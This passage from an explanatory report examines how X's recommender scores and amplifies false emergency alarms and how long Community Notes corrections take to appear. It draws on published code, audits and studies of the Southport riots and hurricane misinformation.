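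That change may reduce quarrels between strangers, but it could help a false alarm that starts among friends. With a reply weight of 20, the alarm in the example would score 0.65. The police denial would still score 0.075, because a police force seldom follows ordinary residents back. The alarm would score nearly nine times as high as the denial, a wider gap than under the 2023 weights.

### How early reactions bring more exposure

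Each reaction to an alarm can lead the system to show it to more people. Amnesty International explains that if many people in a viewer's extended network have liked or replied to a post, the system will consider it for that viewer. In the 2025 code, one measure of how well a post matches a viewer's interests is available only for posts with at least nine likes. codepointer reports in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* that the January 2026 system attaches engagement statistics to each candidate post before scoring it. The ranker therefore has different data for an alarm with many reactions than for an identically worded one with none.

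Suppose 1,000 people see a post in its first ten minutes, their reactions bring it 1,300 new viewers in the next ten, and each later group is again 1.3 times as large as the one before. After an hour, about 12,800 people have seen the post. If each group were instead 0.9 times as large as the last, about 4,700 people would have seen it after an hour, and the total could never pass 10,000. A modest difference in how people react can therefore determine whether a post fades or keeps growing, although even a successful post eventually runs out of new people to reach.

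The loop also favours whichever post comes first. Olly Murs's warning about gunshots in Selfridges had 42 minutes to gather reactions before the police announced they had found nothing. A denial starts with no reactions and competes with an alarm that may have thousands. But a true warning benefits from the same head start, so breaking the loop would also slow the posts people most need to see.

The loop also works more slowly, through the model's training. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users of X, whose For You feeds were more likely to show posts that conflicted with their values than posts that matched them. The researchers think the system wrongly treats angry engagement as a sign of interest. If worried engagement has a similar effect, someone who asks "is this true?" under one alarm may start seeing more alarms,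 though the study did not test warnings.

### Why reports act late

Reports have the largest weight of all, so they might be able to stop a false alarm. With the 2023 weights, the alarm in the example would lose its entire score if the model predicted even a 1 in 800 chance that the viewer would report it.

There is little basis for the model to predict that users will report the post during the first hour, though. Someone who believes that a dam is failing will probably share the warning, and someone who is unsure may ask about it. People can report the post as false only once they have reason to think it is. Amnesty International similarly argues that reports of hateful posts typically take effect after the posts have gone viral.

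The formula applies the −369 weight only to the predicted chance that the current viewer will report the post, and does not subtract a fixed amount for each actual report. Amnesty International also describes the weight as a penalty for posts that receive many reports, which is slightly inaccurate. Actual reports may affect the ranking later by changing what the model learns, or may prompt a moderator to act.

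One advantage of this in an emergency is that a group could not suppress a true warning through the scoring formula simply by reporting it many times. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that mass reporting might still affect X's other safety systems.

### Paying accounts

In the March 2023 code, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The doubling would raise the example alarm's score from 0.455 to 0.91, almost eight times that of an unboosted denial. Twitter usually showed a post to strangers only if somebody in their network had liked it or followed its author, but posts by paying users were exempt from this condition.

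Twitter had published that code two months before verified accounts spread the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. Nobody outside the company knows how much the boost contributed to the picture's spread. The check mark may also have made such posts more convincing, since it had once meant that Twitter had confirmed the author's identity. By mid-2024, according to Amnesty International, subscribers could get a check mark if they had a display name, a profile picture, a confirmed phone number and some recent activity.

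Bekavac and Mayer found that the explicit boosts had disappeared from the working code by September 2025. The ranking model still received the author's paid status as an input, but the release does not show whether this raised or lowered the score. They also found that the code for push notifications still used a service that puts paying users' posts first by default. If X uses that service, a paying user's alarm could reach people who are not looking at their feeds.

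### Alarms that outlast the all-clear

A feed sorted newest first puts an all-clear above the alarm it cancels, as long as the user follows both accounts. A ranked feed may put the alarm on top or leave out the all-clear, and X's code shows how this can happen.

The 2025 code would accept any post up to 48 hours old. The Metropolitan Police's tweet that they were responding to the Oxford Street incident as if it were terrorism would therefore have stayed eligible for recommendation for two days, though the emergency was over within the hour. The tweet was accurate when the police posted it, so even a perfect detector of false posts would have left it in the feed.

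An age limit removes old posts, but new information can make a warning out of date within minutes. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) therefore treats supersession and decay as separate problems. Shortening the limit for all posts would not solve supersession, and it could remove an official flood warning from yesterday that still applies.

X's handling of conversations can make it harder for a correction to reach people. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that if several posts from the same conversation qualify for a feed, the system keeps only the one with the highest score. If the fire service replies to an alarm with a denial, only one of the two posts can appear in a given feed, and the denial also loses a quarter of its score for being a reply. A separate post would avoid both problems for people who follow the fire service. Replying still has some value because people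 who open the conversation can see the denial.

The filter for posts a viewer has already seen does little to help, because it only stops the system from showing the alarm again to someone who has already read it. The system does not record who saw the alarm in order to show them the denial, at least in the steps that Bekavac and Mayer describe. People who have not seen the alarm can still receive it after the emergency has ended.

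### Amnesty International's reading of the code

Amnesty International studied the 2023 code to understand how false claims spread on X after the Southport attack in July 2024. It concluded that the ranker prioritizes conversation regardless of topic and treats a post's popularity as a measure of its value. Apart from filters for material that breaks X's rules, Amnesty found no step that assessed whether a post might cause harm before promoting it. In its view, X's design played a central role in spreading the claims that contributed to the riots.

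The code supports the first part of this argument well. A system that gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like will favour posts that people answer, whether they are asking for help, arguing or passing on a false alarm. The conclusion about Southport is harder to establish. Amnesty International says that nobody can reconstruct from public material how X ranked posts during the riots, because X has not released the trained models, their training data, many of the settings or the systems that enforce its rules. Amnesty also accepts that people use X more in a crisis and share posts with one another, so high view counts may not come from the ranker alone.

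The code was also more than a year old when the riots began. Amnesty International treats the boost for paying users as part of the system at the time, but the public record does not show when X removed it. Amnesty wrote to X in July 2025 to ask about the ranking and any emergency measures, and received no reply. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described the 2023 release as authentic as far as he could tell, but heavily redacted and incomplete.

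### TikTok, YouTube and Facebook

As Engadget noted in 2026, no other major social network has published code from its recommender, so the public knows much less about how the others would score an alarm. Available descriptions suggest that they use similar methods but give weight to different reactions.

In 2021 the New York Times reported on an internal TikTok document that contained a simplified scoring formula. Like X's formula, it was a weighted sum of predictions, but it included predicted watch time as well as likes and comments. The Google paper *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a ranker that relied mainly on expected watch time. Both accounts are old, and neither gives the weights in use today.

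An alarm's score can depend heavily on how much weight the ranker gives to watch time. In 2023, X gave a weight of 0.005 to the probability that someone would watch more than half of a video. Footage of a crowd running down Oxford Street would have gained almost nothing on X from people who watched it without reacting. On a service that ranks by watch time, the same footage could do well even if nobody commented, because people tend to keep watching until they learn what the crowd is running from.

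Meta does not say how much weight Facebook gives to predicted comments. Its report on the most widely distributed content is quarterly, which is too infrequent to follow a false alarm that lasts an afternoon. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is merging large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Such a model might detect from the wording that one post cancels an alarm raised in another. Bekavac and Mayer warn that outsiders would find such a system harder to audit, because a language model can label the same post differently on a second run.

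The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some ways to learn more about ranking. Platforms must explain the main factors in their ranking in plain language, and the largest ones must offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Approved researchers can also request non-public data. The most useful data for studying a false alarm would be a record of which posts the ranker showed, to whom and when, and the weights it was using.

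## Measuring how much the ranker added to the spread

When there is no record of what a ranker showed, people who blame it for spreading a false claim usually cite view counts, which don't show how people came across a post. Some viewers follow the author and would have seen the post in any feed. Others saw it because a friend reposted it, or found it while searching for news. A high count can also mean that fewer people saw the post several times.

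### What to compare the feed with

Amplification is the extra exposure a post gets from the ranker compared with a stated alternative feed, such as one in time order. Suppose a warning about a dam reaches 80,000 people in an hour through a ranked feed. If 50,000 people would have seen it in time order, the ranker added 30,000 people and multiplied the audience by 1.6. If 100,000 would have seen it in time order, the ranker cut the audience by a fifth, even though the view count is the same.

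Researchers can only estimate how far an alarm would have spread in a time-ordered feed, because they can't rerun the same hour with a different feed. They also have to choose the comparison feed, and most choose time order because X users can switch to it. Someone designing an emergency mode might learn more by comparing the usual ranked feed with one that excludes out-of-network posts, or one that gives less weight to predicted replies. A ranker can amplify an alarm relative to one of these feeds but not another, so a claim of amplification means little if the comparison feed isn't specified.

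Reposts make the ranker's contribution harder to estimate. If the ranker shows an alarm to someone who doesn't follow the poster, and she reposts it, her followers may see it in a time-ordered feed too. A researcher who compares their ranked and time-ordered feeds at that moment will find the alarm in both, even though it would not have reached them without the ranker. This comparison measures the ranker's direct effect but can miss the added spread from reposts it prompted.

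### Four ways to estimate amplification

The quickest method is to compare a post's views with its author's follower count. Anyone can do this within minutes of a public post, and recording the views every few minutes shows when they began to rise quickly. If a post has many times more views than its author has followers, it has almost certainly reached people who don't follow the author. But reposts carried messages to such people long before Twitter ranked its feed, so the comparison can't show how much of the spread came from the ranker and how much from users.

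Researchers can look more closely by setting up test accounts, deciding whom each one follows and recording what the platform shows it. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* used automated accounts called drifters on Twitter, and found that the first accounts a drifter followed strongly affected what it saw later. In an emergency, researchers could use such accounts to load the ranked and time-ordered feeds side by side every minute. This could show that the ranker was recommending an alarm to people who did not follow its author, but not how many real people saw it. Researchers would need to start running the accounts before the emergency, because a ranker has little to base its predictions on when an account is new.

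Volunteers can instead donate their own feeds, usually by installing a browser extension that records them. This captures what the ranker shows to people with real habits and histories. The main difficulty is getting enough volunteers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* estimated that Twitter amplified far-left accounts by 21.8 percent for far-left participants who followed them. With only 51 such participants, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.0 to 42.6 percent.

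A single alarm would be even harder to measure. If it appeared near the top of 1 percent of ranked feeds and 0.5 percent of time-ordered ones, the ranker would have doubled the alarm's exposure, but a panel of 800 volunteers would yield only about eight sightings in ranked feeds and four in time-ordered ones. If no volunteer had the alarm in both, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly four times in ten. Most of the panel might also live far from the danger, and a browser extension on a desktop computer misses what people read on their phones while they take shelter.

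Random assignment gives the strongest evidence. Researchers or the platform randomly give some users the ranked feed and others the time-ordered one, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. They can then compare what each group sees and does, including whether people repost an alarm. However, the assignment has to be in place before the emergency starts. People in the two groups also still follow one another, so an alarm the ranker promotes in one group can reach the other through reposts. Assigning whole communities instead of individuals would reduce this problem.

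### Southport in 2024

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. X users soon gave the attacker a false name, Ali al-Shakati, and said he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The police said he was born in the UK. Although the danger was real, the case shows how much investigators can learn from view counts.

Amnesty International cites an estimate of 27 million impressions within 24 hours for posts speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a refugee or a foreigner, or had come by boat. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so someone who read ten of these posts added ten impressions. Posts containing the false name had about 420,000 views, according to a separate count. If both figures are roughly right, posts with the name drew only a small part of the traffic, and a filter for the name would have missed most of the speculation.

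Amnesty also compared views with followers for 292 posts and reposts by Tommy Robinson between 3 and 8 August. He had about 900,000 followers at the time, and 15 percent of the posts and reposts had more than a million views. This is weak evidence of the ranker's effect, since a post could pass a million views if his followers saw it more than once or reposted it. Those days also came well after the attack, when the riots were national news.

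A post by Lucy Connolly is stronger evidence. She called for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers, and the post reached 310,000 views when she had fewer than 9,000 followers. Amnesty infers that algorithmic distribution probably played at least some role. That seems likely, but Amnesty concedes that resharing and heightened interest could also have raised the count, so nobody can estimate from these two numbers what share of the views came from the ranker.

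X also recommended the claim through its top trending topics and search results, where the false name appeared. Changing only the For You ranking would have left both in place, and a public view count would not distinguish views gained through them from views gained through the feed.

Lopes Buarque (2026), in *The X factor*, collected a month of posts from two X accounts around the time of the attack and compared the posts' views with their likes, shares and comments. She concluded that X amplified posts depicting racist conspiracy theories roughly 30 percent more than the other posts. However, her analysis does not compare what the same users would have seen in two different feeds.

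The same limit applies to a comparison of posts from May 2025, after a driver hit spectators at Liverpool's victory parade. The police quickly described the suspect as a white British man from the area. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling Hate* (2025) found 55 posts with false or misleading claims about him, which had 29 million views in total. The credible posts it examined had 24.7 million, including 6.8 million for posts from official sources and emergency services. These totals depend on which posts the researchers included, but they show that a prompt official statement doesn't guarantee more views than the falsehoods get.

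### Evidence that the ranker adds something

Studies that compare feeds directly leave less doubt. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

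Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more anxiety (by 0.23) than tweets from the time-ordered feed. The standard deviations are those of the ratings in the time-ordered feed. Participants also felt more anxious after reading the ranked tweets, though only by 0.12 standard deviations. Overall, they only slightly preferred the ranked tweets, and they liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the time-ordered feed.

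The anxiety result matters most for alarms. If it holds in an emergency, a ranked feed will show more posts expressing fear than a time-ordered one. But Milli and colleagues did not check whether the tweets were true, and a correct flood warning is likely to sound anxious too. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and the data came from ordinary days.

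That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. To see what the ranker changed, they asked participants to run an extension that captured the first 100 posts in both feeds. Several hundred did, yielding 268,532 posts from each feed.

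| | Time-ordered feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Average reposts per post | 453 | 1,836 |
| Average comments per post | 145 | 722 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes as those in the time-ordered feed, probably in part because the newest posts in a time-ordered feed have had little time to collect any. The fall in news is harder to attribute to age. If the ranker also cut the share of news by more than half during an emergency, users would see fewer posts from journalists who were checking the alarm, but also fewer from journalists who were spreading it, as Mail Online did over Oxford Street.

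The random assignment served a different purpose, which was to measure how the feed affected people. Those who moved from time order to ranking used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several political issues. Moving from ranking to time order had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' partial explanation is that the ranker had led some users to follow conservative activists, and these users kept following them after switching it off. This complicates every comparison with time order. If a user follows an alarmist account because the ranker once recommended it, that account's next false alarm will appear in both feeds, and the comparison will understate the ranker's contribution.

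Neither of these teams measured falsehood. Corsi (2023), in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, came closer by using credibility ratings of the websites that tweets linked to. From about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change, collected over two weeks in January 2023, he selected those linking to websites with low or high ratings. He sorted these tweets into 16 groups by engagement and follower count, then compared the views of the two kinds across 1,000 random samples. Among tweets about COVID-19, those with low-credibility links had 19.2 percent more views than those with high-credibility links. Among tweets about climate change, they had 95.8 percent more.

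Matching on engagement does not isolate the ranker's effect. Say two tweets each get 100 reactions, but one has 10,000 views and the other 12,000. The ranker may have favoured the second tweet, or its viewers may have been less inclined to react. The matching was also loose. Most of the difference came from the group with the most engagement and followers, which probably combined accounts of very different sizes. Corsi's percentages give a reason to suspect that the ranker amplified unreliable sources, but they don't measure that amplification.

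### Evidence that people are enough

False claims can spread faster than true ones even without a ranker. The best-known evidence is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 chains of retweets between 2006 and 2017, each carrying a claim that fact-checkers had investigated. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the original poster's follower count and activity, false claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

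The gap was largest for politics but also appeared for terrorism and natural disasters, the categories closest to false alarms. False claims were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The accounts that spread them had fewer followers on average, so follower counts did not explain the claims' spread.

Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that humans rather than bots were responsible, because bots sped up true and false news equally. They did not compare humans with the ranker, but the dates still support their conclusion, because Twitter showed posts in time order for most of the period. The study's main weakness is that it sampled fact-checked claims. Fact-checkers investigate claims that have already attracted attention or argument, so the true ones in the sample may not be typical of true news.

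Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false claims travelled through longer chains of people. Juul and Ugander (2021) found that size largely explains the differences in the chains' shape, according to the summary in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022). A chain involving 10,000 people has more room to grow long than one involving 100. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes Juul and Ugander's view that true and false news differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", or how fast they spread.

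Their correction doesn't change the finding that false news reaches more people. But it makes detectors based on the shape of an alarm's spread less promising, because that shape is unlikely to show which of two equally large alarms is false.

In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts with links to news sites on seven platforms in January 2024. When they compared posts by the same user, those with links to the lowest-quality sites received about 7 percent more likes and shares than those with links to the highest-quality ones. Because the comparison was within each user's posts, the difference can't be explained by people who share poor sources having more followers.

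The pattern held on all seven platforms. It was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in time order, so a ranker cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think readers may prefer novel, negative or moralising material. They add that the gap seems to come more from weak reactions to well-known good sources, such as the New York Times, than from unusually popular bad ones.

X was the only one of the seven platforms with data on views. There, a user's low-quality links also got more views than the same user's higher-quality links, but quality was only a fifth as strongly associated with views as with engagement. The extra engagement evidently did not bring proportionally more views. X may have limited the reach of posts with low-quality links, or the people who reposted them may have had few followers.

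This is hard to reconcile with Corsi's result. He found more views for the same engagement, whereas Mosleh and colleagues found that engagement rose more than views. The difference may come from the year, the topics or Corsi's comparison of different authors. The effect of X's ranker on unreliable sources in general is still unsettled.

The ranker may still add to the spread. If people prefer a false claim, a system trained on their reactions can learn to show it more often. The Mastodon result shows only that switching to time order would not remove that preference.

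### Why a third of the impressions settles nothing

Li and Gao's figures on impressions seem to be evidence against any amplification. The figures cover tweets about the 2024 US election, which Li and Gao also used to study X's scoring formula. Among 18,884 original tweets with links to rated sites, those from low-credibility sources averaged 0.334 times as many impressions as those from high-credibility sources (95 percent interval 0.223 to 0.508). Low-credibility tweets received 20.6 percent of all the impressions.

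The ratio compares what tweets received under one feed and leaves out what they would have received under another, so it does not establish that X favoured reliable news. The invented figures below give the same ratio of one third in two opposite situations.

| | Views in time order | Views in ranked feed | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker favours unreliable sources: unreliable tweet | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
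| Ranker favours unreliable sources: reliable tweet | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1 |
| Ranker favours reliable sources: unreliable tweet | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Ranker favours reliable sources: reliable tweet | 3,000 | 9,000 | 3 |

Large news organisations have many followers, so a gap in their favour would not be surprising even if tweets were shown in time order. The averages also depend on a small number of tweets, because the top tenth received 98.1 percent of the impressions.

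The ratio has even less to do with alarms. Li and Gao judged each tweet by the website it linked to, but only about 10 percent of the tweets in their full collection contained a link, and they could give a credibility label to just 2.2 percent. Someone who posts that she can hear gunfire usually has nothing to link to, so her tweet would have no label whether she was right or wrong. A reliable newspaper can also publish a false alarm, and an unreliable site can pass on a true warning. The same objection applies to Corsi's percentages and the Mastodon result, since both depend on website ratings.

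### How to audit a false alarm

A platform could measure the amplification of alarms directly if it prepared before the next emergency. The audit would go roughly like this:

1. State the comparison feed in advance, and assign a random sample of communities to it. Groups of users who mostly follow one another are suitable, because fewer reposts will leak between feeds.
2. Choose the alarms by a fixed rule, such as every claim of immediate danger at a named place that passes a low number of posts. An audit of only the alarms that went viral would exaggerate the ranker's effect.
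3. Gather every version of each claim, including quotes, screenshots and videos in which somebody speaks it.
4. Log each time a feed displays one of these posts, with the time, screen position and ranking weights, and whether the user follows the author or someone who reposted the post.
5. Every ten minutes, compare the share of people in each group who have seen the alarm at least once. Report the result separately for people near the supposed danger, who may act on it.
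6. At the same moments, work out what a time-ordered feed would have shown the people who had the ranked one. If the two randomly assigned groups differ by more than this calculation suggests, the extra probably came from reposts that the ranker prompted.
7. Once the facts are clear, label each alarm true or false and compare the results. If ranking multiplies the audience of both kinds by 1.6, it favours alarming posts in general. If it multiplies false alarms by 1.6 and true warnings by 1.1, it favours the false ones.

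The auditors would need to study dozens of alarms before they could generalise, because a single alarm would show only what the ranker did on one occasion. Outsiders could attempt a smaller version of the audit with feeds donated by users, if they had recruited a large panel beforehand and could record feeds on phones as well as computers.

Gauthier and colleagues carried out several of these steps, including random assignment and the capture of both feeds, but they grouped posts by popularity, politics and type of account. Milli and colleagues compared the emotions in two feeds, and Corsi compared the sites that tweets linked to. None of them followed a false alarm from its first post to the all-clear. A platform that kept its display logs and left a group of users on a chronological feed could already have done this for past emergencies without publishing the result.

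## Measuring how late corrections arrive

Correction lag is the time between a false post and when a correction becomes visible to people who see the post. A platform that logs who saw a false alarm, and when, can work out how many people saw it before a correction appeared. Most measurements of correction lag come from Community Notes on X. Users write these corrections, and X shows one on a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In emergencies, notes have often taken many hours to appear, and most of the false posts that researchers sampled never got one.

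### Where the time goes

To correct a false alarm, someone has to establish that there is no danger and someone has to write the correction. The platform or its users then have to approve it, and it has to reach the people who saw the alarm.

Suppose a post falsely warns that a dam is failing. An engineer takes an hour to inspect the dam, a volunteer takes 15 minutes to write a note, and other volunteers take six hours to approve it. The note appears 7 hours and 15 minutes after the post. Someone who read the post in the first hour will see the note only if they open the post again after that.

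Establishing the facts can take longer than all the other steps in a correction combined. The police needed almost an hour to rule out a gunman on Oxford Street, and the median false rumour that Zubiaga and colleagues studied took more than 14 hours to settle. Many of the false rumours took 15 to 20 hours, while most of the true ones were settled within 5.

The times for these rumours are only a rough guide to how long false alarms take to correct. The journalists found a tweet that settled the question for 129 of the 227 rumours that proved true or false, and some of the others may have been settled only after data collection ended. The collection also included rumours about President Putin's ten-day absence from public view, which outsiders could hardly check, whereas the operator of a dam can probably answer a question about it much sooner.

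Getting the correction to people is a separate difficulty. Retweets of an unresolved rumour surged in the first few minutes and faded within 20 minutes, and denials were the least-shared tweets. Still, Zubiaga and colleagues cite a study of the 2011 earthquake in Japan in which a false claim about harmful chemicals in the rain spread less after corrections appeared, though the study covered only one rumour. A note appears on the false post itself, so people don't have to share it as they would a separate denial.

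### How Community Notes decides to show a note

X launched Community Notes in 2021 as Birdwatch and began showing notes beneath posts in the main feed in late 2022. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, describes how notes are scored. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's. A statistical model uses their past ratings to place each rater on a single scale, which R Street Institute interprets as political ideology. X shows a note to everyone only if raters on both sides of the scale find it helpful. When Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) collected their data for *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.4 to be shown.

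This rule stops one political camp from voting its own notes through. It also delays notes, because each one needs enough ratings, including some from both sides. If dozens of people rate a note and most of them like it, but nearly all of them lean the same way, X keeps it hidden pending more ratings. In R Street Institute's data from September 2025 to March 2026, most notes never reached a verdict, and those that did took a median of about six hours from submission.

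de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They judged 11 of the notes to be accurate, necessary and up to X's standards, but X had published only two. The posts without notes included false claims that the 2020 US election was stolen.

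Raters may agree more readily about a false alarm, since whether a dam has failed is not usually a political question. Meta uses X's open-source algorithm for its own Community Notes, and it told its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that the algorithm uses only people's past ratings of notes. An expert quoted in the Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) says the main division the algorithm finds among raters could be over a football star. But an alarm that blames migrants or the government could divide raters as an election does.

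A note can also disappear after raters have approved it. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton, which hit Florida in October 2024, was a "manufactured" weather event. After X displayed a note on the claim, the influencer asked followers to vote the note down. Within an hour, according to de la Fuente and colleagues, many users had rated it unhelpful, and X's system then removed it.

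### How long notes have taken

The ISD researchers measured the lag for English-language posts with visible notes from March 2024 to March 2025 and found a median of 15.6 hours. They also examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricane Milton and Hurricane Helene, which had struck two weeks earlier. Together the posts had more than 111 million views, but only five of them (10 percent) had a visible note. Those notes took 46 hours, which the researchers call an average in one place and a median in another. With so few posts, this figure is a very rough estimate.

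Many posts had no visible note because nobody had proposed one. This was true of about half of the hurricane posts without a visible note. The others had at least one proposed note, but it lacked enough helpful ratings. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the researchers looked at 50 posts with false claims about the gunman's identity. Just over 20 percent had a visible note, and almost 15 percent of the others had a proposed one. Faster voting could not have helped most of those posts, because they had no note to vote on.

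Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, reports research by the think tank Demos on the riots that followed the Southport attack. Notes took 7.8 hours on average to appear, and 19.8 hours on 30 July, the day the riots began. Volunteers created 424 notes during the riots, but only 4.6 percent of the posts in the sample had a note that was visible at the time. Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025) and *From Southport to Epping, social media's failure to act*, by the Demos researcher Malik, instead give the 4.6 percent as a share of the notes.

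Every post in the Demos sample had at least a draft note, according to The New World's *the Southport riots and Twitter's failure* (2025). The sample therefore leaves out false posts that nobody tried to correct, and visible notes probably appeared on a smaller share of all false posts than of those in the sample. The Oversight Board cites a separate analysis in which only one of 1,060 posts that five prominent accounts shared at the height of the riots received a note.

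| Posts | Share with a visible note | Time from post to note |
|---|---|---|
| English posts with proposed notes, October 2022 to June 2024 (Chuai and colleagues) | 15% | Median 18.1 hours, mean 61.4 hours |
| English posts with visible notes, March 2024 to March 2025 (de la Fuente and colleagues) | All, by selection | Median 15.6 hours |
| Southport riots, 2024 (Demos) | 4.6% during the riots | Mean 7.8 hours, or 19.8 hours on 30 July |
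| Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 10% | 46 hours |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump, 2024 (de la Fuente and colleagues) | Just over 20% | Not given |

The times in the table cover only posts that got a note, so a system could look fast because it publishes few notes. Anyone judging a platform should also ask what share of posts got one. The median time is usually more informative than the mean, because a few notes that appear weeks late can raise the mean a great deal.

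None of these studies looks at false alarms separately. Most of the crisis posts made false claims about a real attack or storm.

### What a note does once it appears

To find out whether notes slow the spread of a post, Chuai and colleagues collected repost counts for 237,677 posts on which volunteers had proposed notes. They matched posts on which X had displayed a note with similar posts on which it had not, then compared how reposting changed in the two groups after the notes appeared.

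A visible note cut later reposts by 62 percent on average. The reduction grew from 38.6 percent in the first hour to 68.2 percent in the twelfth. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared noted posts with weighted combinations of similar posts and also found that notes substantially reduced engagement.

However, the notes cut the total number of reposts in the first 36 hours by only 15.3 percent. Half of those reposts came within about six hours of posting, and only 13.5 percent of the displayed notes had appeared by then. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if X had displayed every note two hours after the post, the total would have fallen by 53.1 percent. Notes displayed more than 24 hours after the post would have made no significant difference.

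X displayed the notes that raters agreed on rather than choosing at random, so the posts in the comparison group may have been less clearly false, and people may have had less reason to stop sharing them. Matching posts on features such as topic, sentiment and follower count could not fully rule this out.

The effect also varied with the post. Notes cut reposts by 58.9 percent for verified authors and 73.8 percent for others, so a note might slow a celebrity's false alarm less than a stranger's. Notes cut reposts by 64.4 percent on posts with pictures or video and 53.9 percent on posts without, which is encouraging for limiting the spread of fake images of damage.

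The odds that an author would delete a post roughly doubled once it had a visible note, but deleting the post also removes the note.

### How many people see the alarm first

A simple formula shows why the lag matters so much. Assume that exposure to a post is highest at the start and then falls by the same proportion every hour. If a correction appears at time L, the share of all exposures that have already happened is:

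1 − exp(−L/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the time constant, which sets how quickly interest fades. After time τ, 63 percent of the exposures have happened.

The table below uses τ = 6 hours, an assumption taken from a simulation of feed changes. For comparison, it also includes 9 hours, which roughly fits the repost data of Chuai and colleagues, and 1 hour, for an alarm that fades quickly.

| Correction appears after | τ = 1 hour | τ = 6 hours | τ = 9 hours |
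|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 28% | 5% | 4% |
| 1.5 hours | 78% | 22% | 15% |
| 7.25 hours | over 99% | 70% | 55% |
| 15 hours | over 99% | 92% | 81% |
| 46 hours | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Approving notes faster prevents many more exposures when the facts can be established quickly. In the dam example, the note appeared after 7.25 hours. With τ = 6, 70 percent of the exposures had already happened. If volunteers had approved the note in 15 minutes instead of six hours, it would have appeared after 1.5 hours, and the share would have been 22 percent. But if the engineer had needed 14 hours to inspect the dam, the faster approval would only have reduced the share from 97 to 91 percent.

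For notes displayed at two hours, the formula gives a result fairly close to the 53.1 percent reduction in reposts that Chuai and colleagues calculated. With τ = 9, about 80 percent of reposts are still to come at that point, so cutting those by 62 percent would reduce the total by about 50 percent.

Real alarms will not follow the curve exactly. If a ranker keeps showing a post to new viewers, exposure may rise for an hour or more before it falls, which leaves more time for a correction. The formula also counts exposures rather than individual people.

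A platform should also calculate the share for each post and then average the shares, because putting the average lag into the formula can give a very different result. For example, if one note appears after 1 hour and another after 91 hours, the average lag is 46 hours, and the formula gives a share of over 99 percent. The shares for the two notes are actually 15 percent and almost 100 percent, which average 58 percent.

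The average should also include posts that never get a note. With τ = 6 hours and a lag of 15 hours, 8 percent of a post's exposures come after the note. If only one false post in ten gets a note, and the posts have similar audiences, less than 1 percent of all exposures come with a correction.

### Attempts to shorten the lag

Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’* reported that X redesigned its scoring system in October 2024 so that notes could appear less than 20 minutes after a post. The median wait in later data from the R Street Institute was six hours, which suggests that such speed is far from typical.

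X began accepting notes from AI accounts in 2025. R Street Institute examined 423,915 notes from the programme's first seven months with AI writers, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8 percent of the AI notes and 68.5 percent of the human ones. The comparison is not quite fair because writers choose their posts, and the AI accounts may have chosen easier ones.

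The median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. A model can draft a note in seconds, but the note then joins the same queue for human ratings. AI writers could still help with posts for which nobody has proposed a note, which were common in the ISD samples. They also needed fewer ratings for each displayed note, 304 compared with 908 for human writers. R Street Institute suggests that steering raters towards notes by the writers with the best records could nearly double the number of notes that users see.

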